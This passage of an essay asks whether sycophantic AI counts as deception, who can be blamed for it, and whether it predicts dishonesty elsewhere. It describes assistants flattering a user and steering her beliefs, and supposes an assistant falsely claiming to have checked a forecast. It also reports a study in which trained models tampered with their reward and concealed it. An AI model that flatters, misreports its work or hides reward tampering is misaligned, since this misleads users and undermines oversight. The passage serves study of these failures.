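Suppose two patients are wrongly given the all-clear. A laboratory mixed up the first man's samples. The second man's doctor read the result and hid it because she didn't want to spoil his holiday. Both men lose the same months of treatment, but the second can also complain that someone he trusted betrayed him.

The woman with the coffee plan may not have that further complaint against the model in Case 1. The verdict on that case assumed that quasi-beliefs and quasi-intentions are enough for deception. Betrayal and blame seem to require more, such as the ability to understand that one owes somebody honesty and to act on it. A model could therefore deceive her in the strict sense without being a fit target for resentment. If the company wanted her misled, she can blame people there.

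Some people think sycophantic AI harms users equally whether or not it is deceptive. They are right about any single reply, because the words are the same in both cases. Developers should therefore reduce flattery without waiting to settle whether it is deception, and even if it turns out not to be.

The argument is weaker over a longer period, because an assistant in Case 1 has a reason to argue her out of later doubts, while one in Case 2 may agree with them. Deceit can therefore make a mistake harder to correct. However, the simulated assistants still took some users to 99% by following the user's mood, without arguing against doubts.

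Deceit would also be a reason to worry about the assistant's other work. If it tells people false things because they will believe them, it might do the same about its own mistakes, for example by claiming to have checked a sales forecast when it hadn't. A habit of praising excited people gives much less reason to expect that.

The evidence for such a link is thin. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that began with political sycophancy and went on to more serious ways of getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. *Governing AI through character* reports that the models later tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to conceal it in seven of those. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tried to tamper with its reward in 100,000 trials. But the training included much worse behaviour than flattery, so the result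 doesn't show that sycophancy alone leads to concealment. Developers still have a reason to check for concealment elsewhere when an assistant's praise turns out to fall under Case 1.
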